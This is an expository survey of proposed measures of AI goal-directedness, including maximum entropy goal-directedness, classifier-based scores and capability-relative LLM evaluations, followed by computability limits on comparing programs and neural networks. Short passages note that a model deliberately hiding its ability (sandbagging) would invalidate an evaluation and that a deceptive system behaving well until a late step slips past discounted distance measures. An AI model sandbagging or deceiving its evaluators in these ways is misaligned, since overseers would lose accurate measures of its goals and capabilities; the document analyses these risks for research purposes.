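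A theorem in the same paper suggests a partial remedy. If a system's decisions can affect a target only through some intermediate variables, then MEG is at least as high for those variables as for the target, provided that every utility function on each set of variables is allowed. So AlphaGo might look far more goal-directed if one measured board positions as well as results. MacDermott and colleagues instead conclude that observers needn't look arbitrarily far ahead, because a system directed at outcomes next week must also be directed at outcomes tomorrow.

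### Computing the score

The algorithm for a known utility function alternates between two calculations:

1. Starting from some β, work backwards from the last step to find the soft-optimal policy.
2. Compare its expected utility with the system's. If the system does better, increase β, and if it does worse, reduce β.

The process stops when the two expected utilities match. Predictive accuracy is concave in β, so the process can't get stuck at a merely local maximum. For an optimal policy, the best β is infinite, so the algorithm only approaches the correct score, which is finite.

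When the goal is unknown, one can define MEG as the highest score for any utility function in a chosen class. MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust its weights along with β. This search can miss the highest score, so in general its result is a lower bound on MEG.

### Three properties

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG stays the same if one adds a constant to the utility function or multiplies it by any nonzero number. Multiplying the utility by 2, for example, halves the best β. A cruder method would fix β at 1. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the expected log-probability would then be −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with utilities of ±2, so the mouse would appear more goal-directed even though its behaviour had not changed.

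MacDermott and colleagues also prove that MEG lies between zero and the sum of log |A| over all the decisions. The uniform policy scores zero, and a policy scores the maximum if it is the only optimal one. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, so a score of 20 can be high for a short task but low for a long one. They interpret the score as an amount of evidence, and a longer task gives more opportunity to collect it.

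A system has zero MEG for any utility function whose value its decisions cannot influence, because all policies then have the same expected utility, and the most random policy with that utility is the uniform one.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner while avoiding a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it up one square. The goal gives a reward of 10, the cliff −10, and every other square −1.

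The first experiment used *ε-greedy* policies, which act at random with probability ε and otherwise take the best action. The middle column uses the environment's own reward, and the right column uses a search over utility functions.

| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
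| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, apart from a tiny rise in the known-utility score at the end. More surprisingly, the unknown-utility score falls less than the known-utility score. The optimal policy for a single goal square scores 37.8 in the second experiment, so acting at random one time in ten seems to remove over 90% of the known-utility score. That score depends only on the reward earned, and a random move next to a cliff can lose a lot of reward. The unknown-utility score probably falls less because its search can choose a utility function that penalises these moves less heavily.

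In the second experiment, the goal region was 1, 2, 3 or 4 squares long, and the policy was optimal in each case.

| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

An easier goal gives a lower known-utility score because more policies do well on it, so success is weaker evidence that the system is pursuing it. This is the correction for triviality that Shimi wanted, and MEG includes it without a separate weight for the size of the goal. The score doesn't always fall as the goal gets easier, though. It rises from 16.8 to 18.9 when the region grows from three squares to four, although MacDermott and colleagues describe it as decreasing.

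The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy always goes to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explains its behaviour better than the official one. The search gives only a lower bound on this score. With one goal square, it found a score of only 34.3, although the environment's own reward gives 37.8 and the network should be able to represent that reward closely.

### Known limits of MEG

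The result depends heavily on which variables the utility function may use. If it may use the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because a utility function can be contrived to reward exactly the actions that policy takes. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would therefore reveal very little, since that text is its actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving actions out of the utility function, instead of penalising complicated goals. MEG can also be misleadingly low if the utility function leaves out the variable that the system's goal depends on. A low score therefore shows a lack of evidence for a goal, and the system may still have one.

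Two almost identical policies can also have very different scores. In the corridor, suppose the s10 policy is changed only in s1, so that it goes back instead of forward. The Hamming distance between the two policies is 0.01, but the new one never leaves the start, and its score on {s10} falls from 68.6 to about 0.09. The low score is reasonable if the system really will start in s1, but misleading if the test just happens to start in the one state where the system behaves unusually. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing the system under deliberate changes to its environment might separate real goals from those that merely predict behaviour in familiar conditions, but they leave this to future work.

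The last mouse in the table, which usually heads away from the cheese, shows another peculiarity of MEG. Multiplying the utility by −1 doesn't change the score, so a policy that does as badly as possible scores as high as one that does as well as possible. One defence is that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues also offer a correction that makes the score negative if the system does worse than random. This correction assumes that a system that does badly at something isn't trying to do it, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

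The calculation also requires running other policies in the environment, so recordings of the system are not enough. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop and expect that the computation may be intractable in large environments.

### Policies that are optimal for many rewards

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, replaces the single goal with a large number of random ones. One can pick a policy directly at random, or one can pick a random reward function and then take a policy that is best for it. Their score is a likelihood ratio:

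G(π) = P(π | best for a random reward) / P(π | random policy).

The recycling robot has six deterministic policies, so a random choice picks each with probability 1/6. If one policy were best for a third of all random rewards, its score would be (1/3)/(1/6) = 2. A variant uses *sparse* rewards, which are close to zero in most places, as a substitute for simple goals.

Calculating these probabilities directly is feasible only in small problems, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two sources. If the classifier assigns probability p to a policy having come from a reward, Bayes' rule gives G = p/(1 − p). In the robot example, a perfect classifier would output 2/3, so G is again 2.

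They generated 10,000 random decision processes with ten states and four actions each, where every state had an action that led back to itself. They solved half of them to obtain optimal policies and assigned random policies to the other half. The most useful feature for the classifier was whether a policy stayed in the same state, followed by the number of other states within reach along its path, and then the time it took to enter a loop. Optimal policies tended to avoid staying in the same state and to keep more options open, which fits earlier work by Turner and colleagues on why optimal policies tend to seek power.

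These clues might reflect the test environments more than goals. Xu and Rivera removed the special structure, made the transitions random, and drew 10,000 reward functions. Even the most common optimal policy appeared only one to three times, so being optimal for some reward hardly distinguishes a policy from a random one there. The classifier also couldn't reliably separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary rewards.

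Xu and Rivera then trained policies on random rewards in Taxi, a small game in which a driver delivers a passenger, and used a neural network as the classifier. It learned to separate its training groups but did badly on some further tests. When they altered 70 to 80 actions in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifier's ratings barely changed. When they instead replaced about half of the actions that left the taxi where it was, the ratings went up. The classifier seems to have learned how often a policy stands still. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that these results are inconclusive and that there is no agreed ground truth to check them against.

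In their last experiment, they studied internal activity instead of behaviour. They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, with a training signal from either every token (a word or part of a word) or, in sparse training, one random token per sequence. A classifier that read the models' activations could still tell the two kinds of training apart on a second maths dataset. But a classifier that can detect sparse training doesn't necessarily detect goals.

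### Telic distance

A distance can also run from a policy to a set of desired outcomes, without any reference policies. Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over *experiences*, which are sequences of observations and actions. Distributions that are equally good for the goal form a *telic state*. If P_π is the distribution that policy π produces and S is the telic state one wants to reach, the *telic distance* is

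D_KL(P\*‖P_π), where P\* is the distribution in S that is closest to P_π.

Suppose the goal is for the mouse to get the cheese at least 95% of the time. A mouse that gets it 80% of the time is at a distance of

0.95 log(0.95/0.8) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.2) ≈ 0.094.

By Sanov's theorem, a result about the probability of unusual samples, the chance that this mouse meets the 95% standard by luck over N trials shrinks roughly like exp(−0.094 N), where 0.094 is the mouse's distance. A mouse that always gets the cheese already meets the standard, so its distance is zero.

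Amir and colleagues guide learning by changing a policy in the direction that reduces the distance. In their main example, an agent takes a random walk of 30 steps and should end up in one region and not in another. It can change its policy only by a limited KL divergence at a time. When they move the desired region further away, the agent can no longer reach its goal in one change, so their algorithm adds an intermediate goal.

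Telic distance has clear weaknesses as a score for goal-directedness. A clumsy mouse that tries hard is further from the goal than a lucky one. The measure has no random baseline, so a policy can be at distance zero simply because the goal is easy. There may also be no policy that can produce P\*. If wind blew the mouse off course in a tenth of all trials, no policy could meet the 95% standard, but the distance to it would still be finite.

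### Performance relative to capability

If a measure rewards success, it needs some way to allow for ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticise earlier measures, including MEG, for often equating goal-directedness with performance. The cancellation above shows that for a known utility this is fair. They define goal-directedness as a propensity to use one's resources and capabilities for a given goal, and score it as

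GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_best] − E[R_random]).

R_π is the system's return on a task, R_random is the return from random actions, and R_best is the return the system could get by fully using its capabilities, so a weak system can score 1. If random actions produced towers averaging 15 cm, and a model built 17 cm towers but could have built 18 cm ones, its score would be (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3.

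To estimate R_best, Everitt and colleagues split each task into subtasks and test the model on them separately. Their tasks involve stacking three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In some tasks the model has to measure the blocks. It can take any number of measurements, each with a typical error of 10%.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
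| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | The same, but also build the towers despite random errors and distractions | The above, plus building |
| Combined | The same, but measure the blocks first | All of these |

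For the first task, R_best is estimated by simulation. Each repetition adds the model's errors from the separate height test to the true heights of the blocks, then picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The estimate is the average height of the resulting towers over 10,000 repetitions.

The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. None was fully goal-directed on the information gathering or combined tasks, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the shortfall might be noise. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't take any.

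Goal-directedness scores depended on how well a model did relative to its abilities, so they could differ from its raw performance. No model did the plan and execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. Two GPT-4 models were nearly perfect at building when that was all they had to do, but they were no better than the others at the full task, so their scores were lower. The models ranked roughly the same across the four tasks. In a test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, telling it to "really go for it" improved its performance but left it well below its estimated ability.

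Language models may do worse when they have more text to deal with, but this does not fully explain the low scores. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, and the models usually did better this way than on the whole task.

The method depends on models using their full ability in the subtasks. If they don't, R_best will be too low and the score too high. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones, which seems plausible, but a model that deliberately hid its ability in the subtasks would invalidate the score. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt, and a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing another goal from its training, such as keeping its answers short. The models tested are now old. The team also tried models that reason at length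 before answering, but excluded them because they often invented the environment's responses.

### Whether the score describes the system

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, argues that all such scores measure only how well a formal model fits a system. Several of its examples are variations on the mouse, and MEG works better on some than on others.

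In the first case there is no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and MEG is zero, by the third property above. Rajcic and Søgaard nevertheless conclude that wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese, and that any agent counts as directed at whatever it can't influence. They reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score available here, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That would matter if MEG were a percentage of the maximum, since it would then be 0/0, but MEG is an amount of evidence, so zero is the right answer.

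Rajcic and Søgaard's second example replaces the mouse with a stone, and they accept that the same property may deal with it. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They think the answer depends on what it means to affect the utility. MacDermott and colleagues state their result for diagrams with no arrow from the decision to the utility, and someone might draw one here. However, the proof only needs all policies to have the same expected utility, and in the black hole example they do, whether or not the diagram has that arrow. The score becomes positive only if the utility function distinguishes between falling in from the left and from the right, which would be a different goal.

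The objection about *granularity* is much harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If the only food in the grid is one piece of cheddar, each outcome has the same utility under all of these goals, so they have the same MEG. None of the three properties helps to choose between them. A related problem appears in CliffWorld, where the policy that was optimal for four goal squares scored 18.9 on that goal and 35.4 on the best alternative the search found. Changing the environment can rule out some candidates, as Collman suggested for focus, but one can always invent a finer distinction that nobody has tested.

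In another example, two mice move at the same time, each reacting to the other's decision. The diagram contains a loop, which MEG's definition doesn't allow, and the known methods for solving such games quickly become infeasible. If the mice react only to each other's earlier moves, the loop disappears, and one can treat the second mouse as part of the first one's environment. But MEG compares the first mouse with soft-optimal mice that would have behaved differently, and a real opponent might have adapted to that behaviour. The objection is therefore serious for systems that interact with people or other AI systems.

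Rajcic and Søgaard are equally sceptical about examining a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and found that a second classifier couldn't predict from the raw weights which task a network had learned. They take this as evidence that networks don't encode goals directly, though they grant that the failure may be due to the classifier. Their test also differs from Xu and Rivera's, which used activations.

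The title of Rajcic and Søgaard's paper overstates their disagreement with MacDermott and colleagues. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence for goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, and Rajcic and Søgaard don't consider such measures fundamentally misguided. Once people agree on the environment, the variables and the class of utility functions, MEG has a single correct value, so they can disagree only about those initial choices. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe agents in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence, without defining goals first. But to call an agent persistent, an observer has to say what it persists in, which requires much the same choices.

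## Why comparing programs runs into uncomputability

Most of the measures described so far start from a policy, but someone scoring a real system usually has its code instead and has to work out the policy from that.

Flint's objection to focus was about this step. Flint compared the step to looking for a distance between Python source files that reflects how similarly they behave, and raised the halting problem, thinking of networks that could learn to run any program.

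In their exchange, Flint claims that no algorithm can compute a behavioural distance from source code, which is true of some distances but not others. Shimi makes a separate claim, that no algorithm can compute a distance between the programs' internals. Whether this is true depends on what the distance is supposed to ignore. Flint's claim also matters for Shimi's plan to compute goal-directedness from internal structure.

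### A policy that waits for another program to halt

Take any program P, and let a system choose between left and right at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. Here are two policies for it:

```
def policy_a(n):
    return "left"

def policy_b(n):
    if halts_within(P, n):
        return "right"
    return "left"
```

The function `halts_within` runs P for n steps and reports whether P has stopped. It always finishes, so both policies choose an action at every step. If P never halts, the two policies are identical. If P halts after h steps, policy B goes left until step h and right from then on. An algorithm that could determine from source code whether two policies are equal would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

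For example, P could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that there is no such number. Determining whether policies A and B are the same would settle the conjecture.

Flint's word "equivalent" is accurate for policies that always answer, because the reduction also works in the other direction. Someone who could solve the halting problem could write a program that compares two policies step by step and stops at the first difference, and ask whether it halts. Programs that may give no answer on some inputs are harder to compare. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, notes that this version is Π⁰₂-complete, so even a solution to the halting problem would not be enough. Such a solution could show whether a program answers on one given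 input, but comparing programs requires knowing this for every input.

Finding a difference is much easier than confirming that there is none. If two policies that always answer differ somewhere, running them side by side will eventually reveal it. If they are equal, the comparison goes on forever, and the observer can never conclude from this that no difference will turn up. Uncomputability means only that no single method works for every pair, so people can still prove equality in particular cases. For example, the recycling robot's lookup table and search program have only two states to check.

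### Which behavioural distances one can approximate

A measure of goal-directedness may not need exact equality. An approximate distance would often be enough, and whether one can compute it depends on how much weight late steps get. Suppose later steps count for less, as rewards do:

d(A, B) = (1 − γ) Σ γⁿ · [A and B differ at step n],

where the bracket is 1 if the policies differ and 0 if they don't. To approximate this, one can run both policies for N steps and ignore the rest, which can add at most γᴺ. With γ = 0.9, 44 steps give the distance to within 0.01, and 132 steps give it to within one part in a million. This works for any two programs that always answer.

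Whether the distance is exactly zero remains undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly in every case. If P halts after h steps, the distance between policies A and B is γʰ. For h = 1,000 that is about 10⁻⁴⁶, and a calculation that stops after 44 steps gives zero. This tiny error can matter, because a deceptive system that behaves well until some late moment has the same form as policy B, and discounting makes its change of behaviour count for almost nothing.

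A worst-case distance, which takes the largest difference at any step, would reflect the change, but no algorithm can even approximate it. For policies A and B, this distance is 0 if P never halts and 1 if P does, so an algorithm that could always estimate it with an error below ½ would solve the halting problem. The same is true of the long-run share of steps on which the policies differ, because policy B never switches back after switching to the right.

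Uncomputability also affects Collman's proposal to score a system in the environment where its policy is furthest from the reference set. If there are infinitely many numbered environments, a program could pursue its goal in environment n unless another program, P, has halted within n steps. Its worst-case score then depends on whether P ever halts. Using a finite list of environments avoids this problem, as does taking a weighted average whose weights add up to 1.

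These calculations all assume that both programs always return an action. If a program runs P to the end before it first goes left, no algorithm can decide for every P whether the program will ever move. There is also no algorithm that can identify which programs always return an action.

### Rice's theorem and focus

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the halting argument to any property of what a program computes. Let F be a set of functions that may be undefined for some inputs. If some programs compute functions in F and others do not, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its function is in F.

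Having a focus above some number c is such a property. Two programs with the same policy have the same focus, however different their code. If c is a sensible threshold, some programs have a focus above c. Others do not, since a program that never chooses an action has no policy and therefore no focus. So no algorithm can decide from source code which programs have a focus above c.

To prove this case, let G be a program with a focus above c. For any program P, write a new program that runs P, discards the result, and then acts exactly as G does. If P halts, the new program has G's policy and a focus above c. If P doesn't halt, the new program never acts. A method for deciding whether the new program's focus is above c would therefore decide whether P halts.

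This argument relies on a program that may never act. If the programs always answer, the distance is discounted, and there is a single, computable reference policy, one can approximate the distance closely enough to tell which side of the threshold it falls on, unless the focus is exactly c. The reference set may be a bigger obstacle. Shimi's post describes the set of all policies that any reinforcement learning method could produce as "really, really uncomputable".

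### Edit distance and harmless rewrites

Some distances between implementations are computable. The *edit distance* between two texts, for example, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. A standard algorithm computes it in time proportional to the product of the texts' lengths.

Edit distance doesn't measure how differently two programs work. In the robot's table program, shortening the variable name "state" to "s" in both places takes eight character edits and changes nothing about how the program works. Replacing "recharge" with "wait" in the table takes only seven, but the robot stops recharging.

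One can fix this by giving all variables standard names, in order of appearance, before comparing the texts. One can also remove comments and sort lines whose order makes no difference. These steps are all computable, but each deals with only one kind of rewrite. Ideally the distance would ignore every rewrite that makes no difference.

Policies A and B show why that is impossible. Policy B is policy A with an extra check, which is harmless if P never halts and changes the policy if P does halt. Suppose a distance is at most 1 for every harmless addition and more than 1 whenever two programs have different policies. Being able to compute that distance between A and B for any P would solve the halting problem. The distance was meant to compare structure, but whether a rewrite is harmless depends on behaviour.

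The check takes time because it runs P for n steps. A distance that counts running time could therefore treat A and B as different in either case, and this argument would not apply to it. But that distance would no longer ignore all rewrites that leave behaviour unchanged, because some of them make a program slightly slower.

### Information distance

Instead of counting edits from a fixed list, one can ask how much information it takes to get from one text to the other. Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, a version of an article from 1998, write K(x|y) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives y as input. The *information distance* is

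E(x, y) = max{ K(x|y), K(y|x) }.

Up to a small logarithmic term, this is also the length of the shortest single program that converts x to y and y to x. One of their examples is a photograph and its negative. Every pixel differs, so the Hamming distance is maximal, but "invert every pixel" is a very short program. Renaming a variable throughout a program is similar.

Information distance, E, is also universal among the distances D that meet two conditions set by Bennett and colleagues. An algorithm must be able to approximate D from above, with estimates that never rise, and for each x, the sum of 2^−D(x,y) over all other strings y must be below 1. The second condition prevents too many strings from being close to x. Without some such condition, one could make a distance smaller just by dividing it by a large number. As *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* explains, for every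 D that meets both conditions there is a constant c such that E(x, y) ≤ D(x, y) + c. So two texts that are close under any of these distances are also close under information distance, apart from the constant.

Information distance is still a questionable measure of how differently two programs work. Adding a random million-bit comment to a program moves it about a million bits away from the original, although the comment does nothing. The distance can also be small between programs that work very differently, such as a short game-playing program that searches for its moves and an enormous table that lists the same moves. A short program can produce the table by running the search in every position, so K(table | search program) is small. K(search program | table) is at most about the length of the search program. The distance between the two is therefore at most about that length, however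 large the table is. Information distance ignores computing time, as Bennett and colleagues stress, and computing time is much of the difference between searching for moves and looking them up.

Information distance, E, is also uncomputable. The distance from x to the empty text is K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, up to a constant, so an algorithm for E would compute K to within a constant. If there were an exact algorithm for K, a program could use it to search through all strings until it found one with a complexity of at least a million bits. That program might be only a few thousand bits long, but it outputs the string, so the string's complexity would be at most a few thousand bits, a contradiction. An algorithm for E would lead to the same contradiction, despite the constant.

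Dividing by the complexity of the texts makes distances between small and large programs easier to compare:

N(x, y) = max{ K(x|y), K(y|x) } / max{ K(x), K(y) }.

This *normalised information distance* lies between 0 and 1, apart from small errors. Estimates of E can only fall as one finds shorter programs, but both the numerator and the denominator of N can fall, so estimates of N may rise or fall.

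Terwijn, Torenvliet and Vitányi (2009), in *Nonapproximablity of the Normalized Information Distance*, a preprint of a 2011 article, proved that N cannot be approximated to any reasonable precision by estimates that only fall or only rise. For texts of n bits, no sequence of falling estimates always ends up within (log n)/n of N. The preprint also rules out rising estimates that always end up with an error of ½ or less. Bauwens and Blinnikov (2020), in *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated*, give this second result for errors strictly below ½, which is safer because the constant guess ½ is never wrong by more than ½ if N lies between 0 and 1.

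Bauwens and Blinnikov extended the first result to every error below ½. So no algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee than one that answers ½ for every pair of texts.

No program can compute estimates that rise towards the normalised distance N, and the argument resembles the one for Kolmogorov complexity. For large n, some pairs of n-bit texts have an N of at least ½. If a program could compute rising estimates, it could search for such a pair and stop as soon as an estimate reached ½. But the search can be repeated by anyone who knows n, and either text reveals n by its length, so a very short program converts either text into the other. Their normalised distance is therefore close to zero, which contradicts the estimate.

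In practice, people replace K with the length of a compressed file. Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues describe successful uses of this method in bioinformatics, music clustering and machine translation in *Normalized Information Distance* (2008). The substitute is easy to compute, but Bauwens and Blinnikov's theorem implies that any such substitute is wrong by nearly ½ for some pairs. That error may be acceptable for sorting music, but it is more of a concern for comparing AI systems, because someone may have written or trained the code in a way that hides what it shares with other code.

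### Chains of rewrites that preserve behaviour

Doubrovinski's metric compares only programs that compute the same function, such as the robot's table and search program.

The distance between two programs is based on rewriting rules. A rule is an algorithm that turns any program into one that computes the same function, for example by renaming variables or removing comments. A chain of these rules can turn one program into another. A chain's difficulty is the description length of its most complicated rule, and the distance is the difficulty of the easiest chain between the two programs.

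Programs with the same function can still be far apart, because a rule has to preserve the function of every program it might be applied to. Suppose a file contains two blocks of code and a switch that determines which one runs. If the table is in the active block, we can write the search program into the inactive block one character at a time and then flip the switch. Each added character is a simple change that doesn't affect behaviour, but flipping the switch would change the behaviour of files whose two blocks do different things. A rule that flips the switch only when it is safe must determine whether the blocks are equivalent, and no algorithm can do that in general. The rule therefore has to contain information about the particular programs, which makes it long.

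There is always one such rule, which replaces one exact text with another and leaves all other programs unchanged. Its length is roughly the complexity of the two texts together, so the robot's two short controllers can't be very far apart. But Doubrovinski proves that for every function there are programs as far apart as one likes. If all programs for a function were within some fixed distance, a finite number of rules would connect them. One could then list all the programs that compute the function by applying those rules repeatedly to one program, which is impossible by a stronger version of Rice's theorem.

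The metric also has the attractive property that replacing a subroutine with a different version moves the whole program by no more than the distance between the two versions, plus a constant. But for functions defined on infinitely many inputs, Doubrovinski proves that no algorithm can approximate the metric even roughly, and that being able to solve the halting problem would not help. Someone who could decide whether a program halts on *every* input could compute the metric exactly.

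These results come from a single-author preprint, but the reason for the difficulty is clear. A rule is allowed only if it preserves the behaviour of all programs, so defining this structural distance involves infinitely many behavioural comparisons. Edit distance avoids them by using a fixed list of operations, regardless of how they affect the program.

### Whether two programs are the same algorithm

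Perhaps a structural distance should ignore only the rewrites that leave the *algorithm* unchanged. The robot's table and search program would then count as different, and a program and its renamed copy would count as the same. The logician Richard Shore had asked for a precise definition of when two programs express the same algorithm, but Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that there isn't one.

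Blass and colleagues first consider Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual version divides and keeps the remainder, while Euclid's own version subtracts repeatedly. For 1,000 and 3, the first takes two divisions and the second takes 335 subtractions. Most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm. But the difference may matter to someone who has to run the program, or to a child who has learned to subtract but not to divide. Blass and colleagues conclude that whether the two versions are the same algorithm depends on what one wants the algorithm for.

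The result also depends on the level of detail at which programs are compared. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction, so two versions of a division program can become the same program. A comparison of the low-level code would then find no difference, even though the programmers might have had different ideas in mind.

Another of their examples resembles the contrast between search and lookup. A program has to find its way down a six-level tree of 63 yes-or-no questions. It can ask one question on each level and let the answer determine the next, which takes six questions. Or it can ask all 63 at once and look up the combination of answers in a table with 2⁶³ rows. Intermediate programs ask the first k questions at once and the rest one at a time. Going from k to k + 1 seems like a trivial change in bookkeeping, but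 62 such changes turn one program into the other.

"The same algorithm" is therefore vague in the way "a heap of sand" is, where no single grain's removal turns the heap into something else. If each program in the series is the same algorithm as the next, the first should be the same algorithm as the last, which few people would accept. The structural view of goals has a similar problem. One could turn the robot's search program into a table by storing more and more of its scores in advance, and no single step would obviously remove its goal.

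A distance can handle such a series better than a yes-or-no definition, because many small distances can add up to a large one. But in Doubrovinski's metric, the distance between the ends of a series is at most that of its largest step, apart from a constant, so small steps never add up. Blass and colleagues also point out that there is no natural metric on programs, and the choice of metric would depend on its purpose for the same reasons as before.

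A more modest approach is to compare what programs do while they run. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) proposes that two functional programs express the same algorithm if they have the same execution traces, which are records of the steps they go through. If both programs finish on a finite set of test inputs, we can record their traces and compare them. The comparison doesn't cover other inputs, a weakness it shares with testing behaviour.

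### Stochastic policies with finite memory

Behavioural distances can cause problems even when the policies themselves are available, although Shimi's answer to Flint could suggest otherwise. The corridor's distances required only arithmetic, but uncomputability can arise even for policies that a small table describes completely.

A *hidden Markov model* can describe a system with a finite number of internal states. At each step, the system randomly chooses an action and its next internal state, with fixed probabilities, until it stops. An observer sees the actions but not the internal states. The system's behaviour is the probability of every possible sequence of actions. The total variation distance can compare these probabilities for two systems, just as it compared those of single actions.

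Kiefer (2018), in *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models*, proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether this distance is greater than a given threshold. The proof uses a *probabilistic automaton*, a machine that reads a word letter by letter, moves randomly between a finite number of states, and accepts the word if it ends in one of certain states. No algorithm can decide in general whether there is a word that such a machine accepts with a probability above ½. Kiefer turns this question into one about distance:

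1. Build two systems that both start by producing a random word, with the same probability for each word.
2. Let one system finish with the signal "yes" half the time and with "other" half the time.
3. Let the other system run the automaton on the word while producing it, and finish with "yes" if the automaton accepts and "no" if it doesn't.
4. If the automaton accepts no word with a probability above ½, the distance between the systems equals the probability that the second one finishes with "no", which is easy to calculate. If it does accept such a word, the distance is larger than this.

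Deciding whether the distance exceeds the calculated number would therefore answer the undecidable question about the automaton. The excess can be tiny. With a two-letter alphabet, a single 20-letter word that the automaton accepts with probability 0.6 raises the distance by only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, but one based on linear algebra can quickly decide this for two hidden Markov models. The distance between the models can also be approximated to any precision, although computing many digits may take infeasibly long. Only comparing the distance with an exact threshold is undecidable. This causes difficulty only when the distance is extremely close to the threshold, and accepting a small margin of error around the threshold avoids the problem.

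Kiefer's proof also depends on internal states that the observer cannot see. It doesn't apply to the recycling robot, whose policies depend only on the visible level of its battery. Kiefer suggests further work on models in which every output reveals the next state. In 2018 it was still unknown whether an algorithm could decide if the distance is *at least* as large as the threshold, rather than strictly greater.

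## What is still hard when the policies are finite neural networks

The undecidability results apply to programs that can run for any length of time and use any amount of memory. Real neural networks can't do either. A feedforward network, which passes its input through a fixed series of layers, always answers after the same number of steps, and a computer stores each of its numbers in a fixed number of bits. If the number of possible inputs is finite, one can compare two networks by running both on every input. The halting argument also fails for systems with bounded memory. A deterministic program with M bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ configurations, so if it is still running after that many steps, it has repeated one and will never stop.

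This helps very little in practice. A network with 300 yes-or-no inputs, far fewer than the pixels in a small photograph, has 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. At 10¹⁸ inputs per second, trying them all would take about 6 × 10⁶⁴ years. So the useful question is whether any method is much faster than trying every input.

### A policy built from a logical formula

There is probably no method that can quickly decide, for every pair of finite neural networks, whether they compute exactly the same policy. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) supports this with a short proof based on *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "x or y or not z", is true. No known method is fast for all formulas.

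Wurm turns a formula with m clauses into a network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each variable becomes an input to the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

1. The first layer calculates a value for each variable and its negation, which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
2. The second layer adds up the three values in each clause and caps the sum at 1, so a clause gets 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
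3. The next unit adds up the clauses, which gives the number of true ones.
4. The last unit subtracts m − 1 and applies the ReLU. The result is 1 if all the clauses are true and 0 otherwise.

A policy that goes right if the output is above ½ and left otherwise is the same as "always go left" exactly when the formula has no solution.

For example, the clauses "x or y", "not x or y" and "x or not y" are all true only when x and y are both true, so the network goes right on that input and left on the other three. (The clauses have two terms each to keep the example short.) If we add the clause "not x or not y", every input makes exactly three of the four clauses true, and the network always goes left. Inputs between 0 and 1 don't change this, because Wurm proves that rounding an input to zeros and ones never lowers its score.

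The network is also small. A formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses needs about 3,200 units, so a fast way to check whether two networks are equal would also be a fast way to solve satisfiability.

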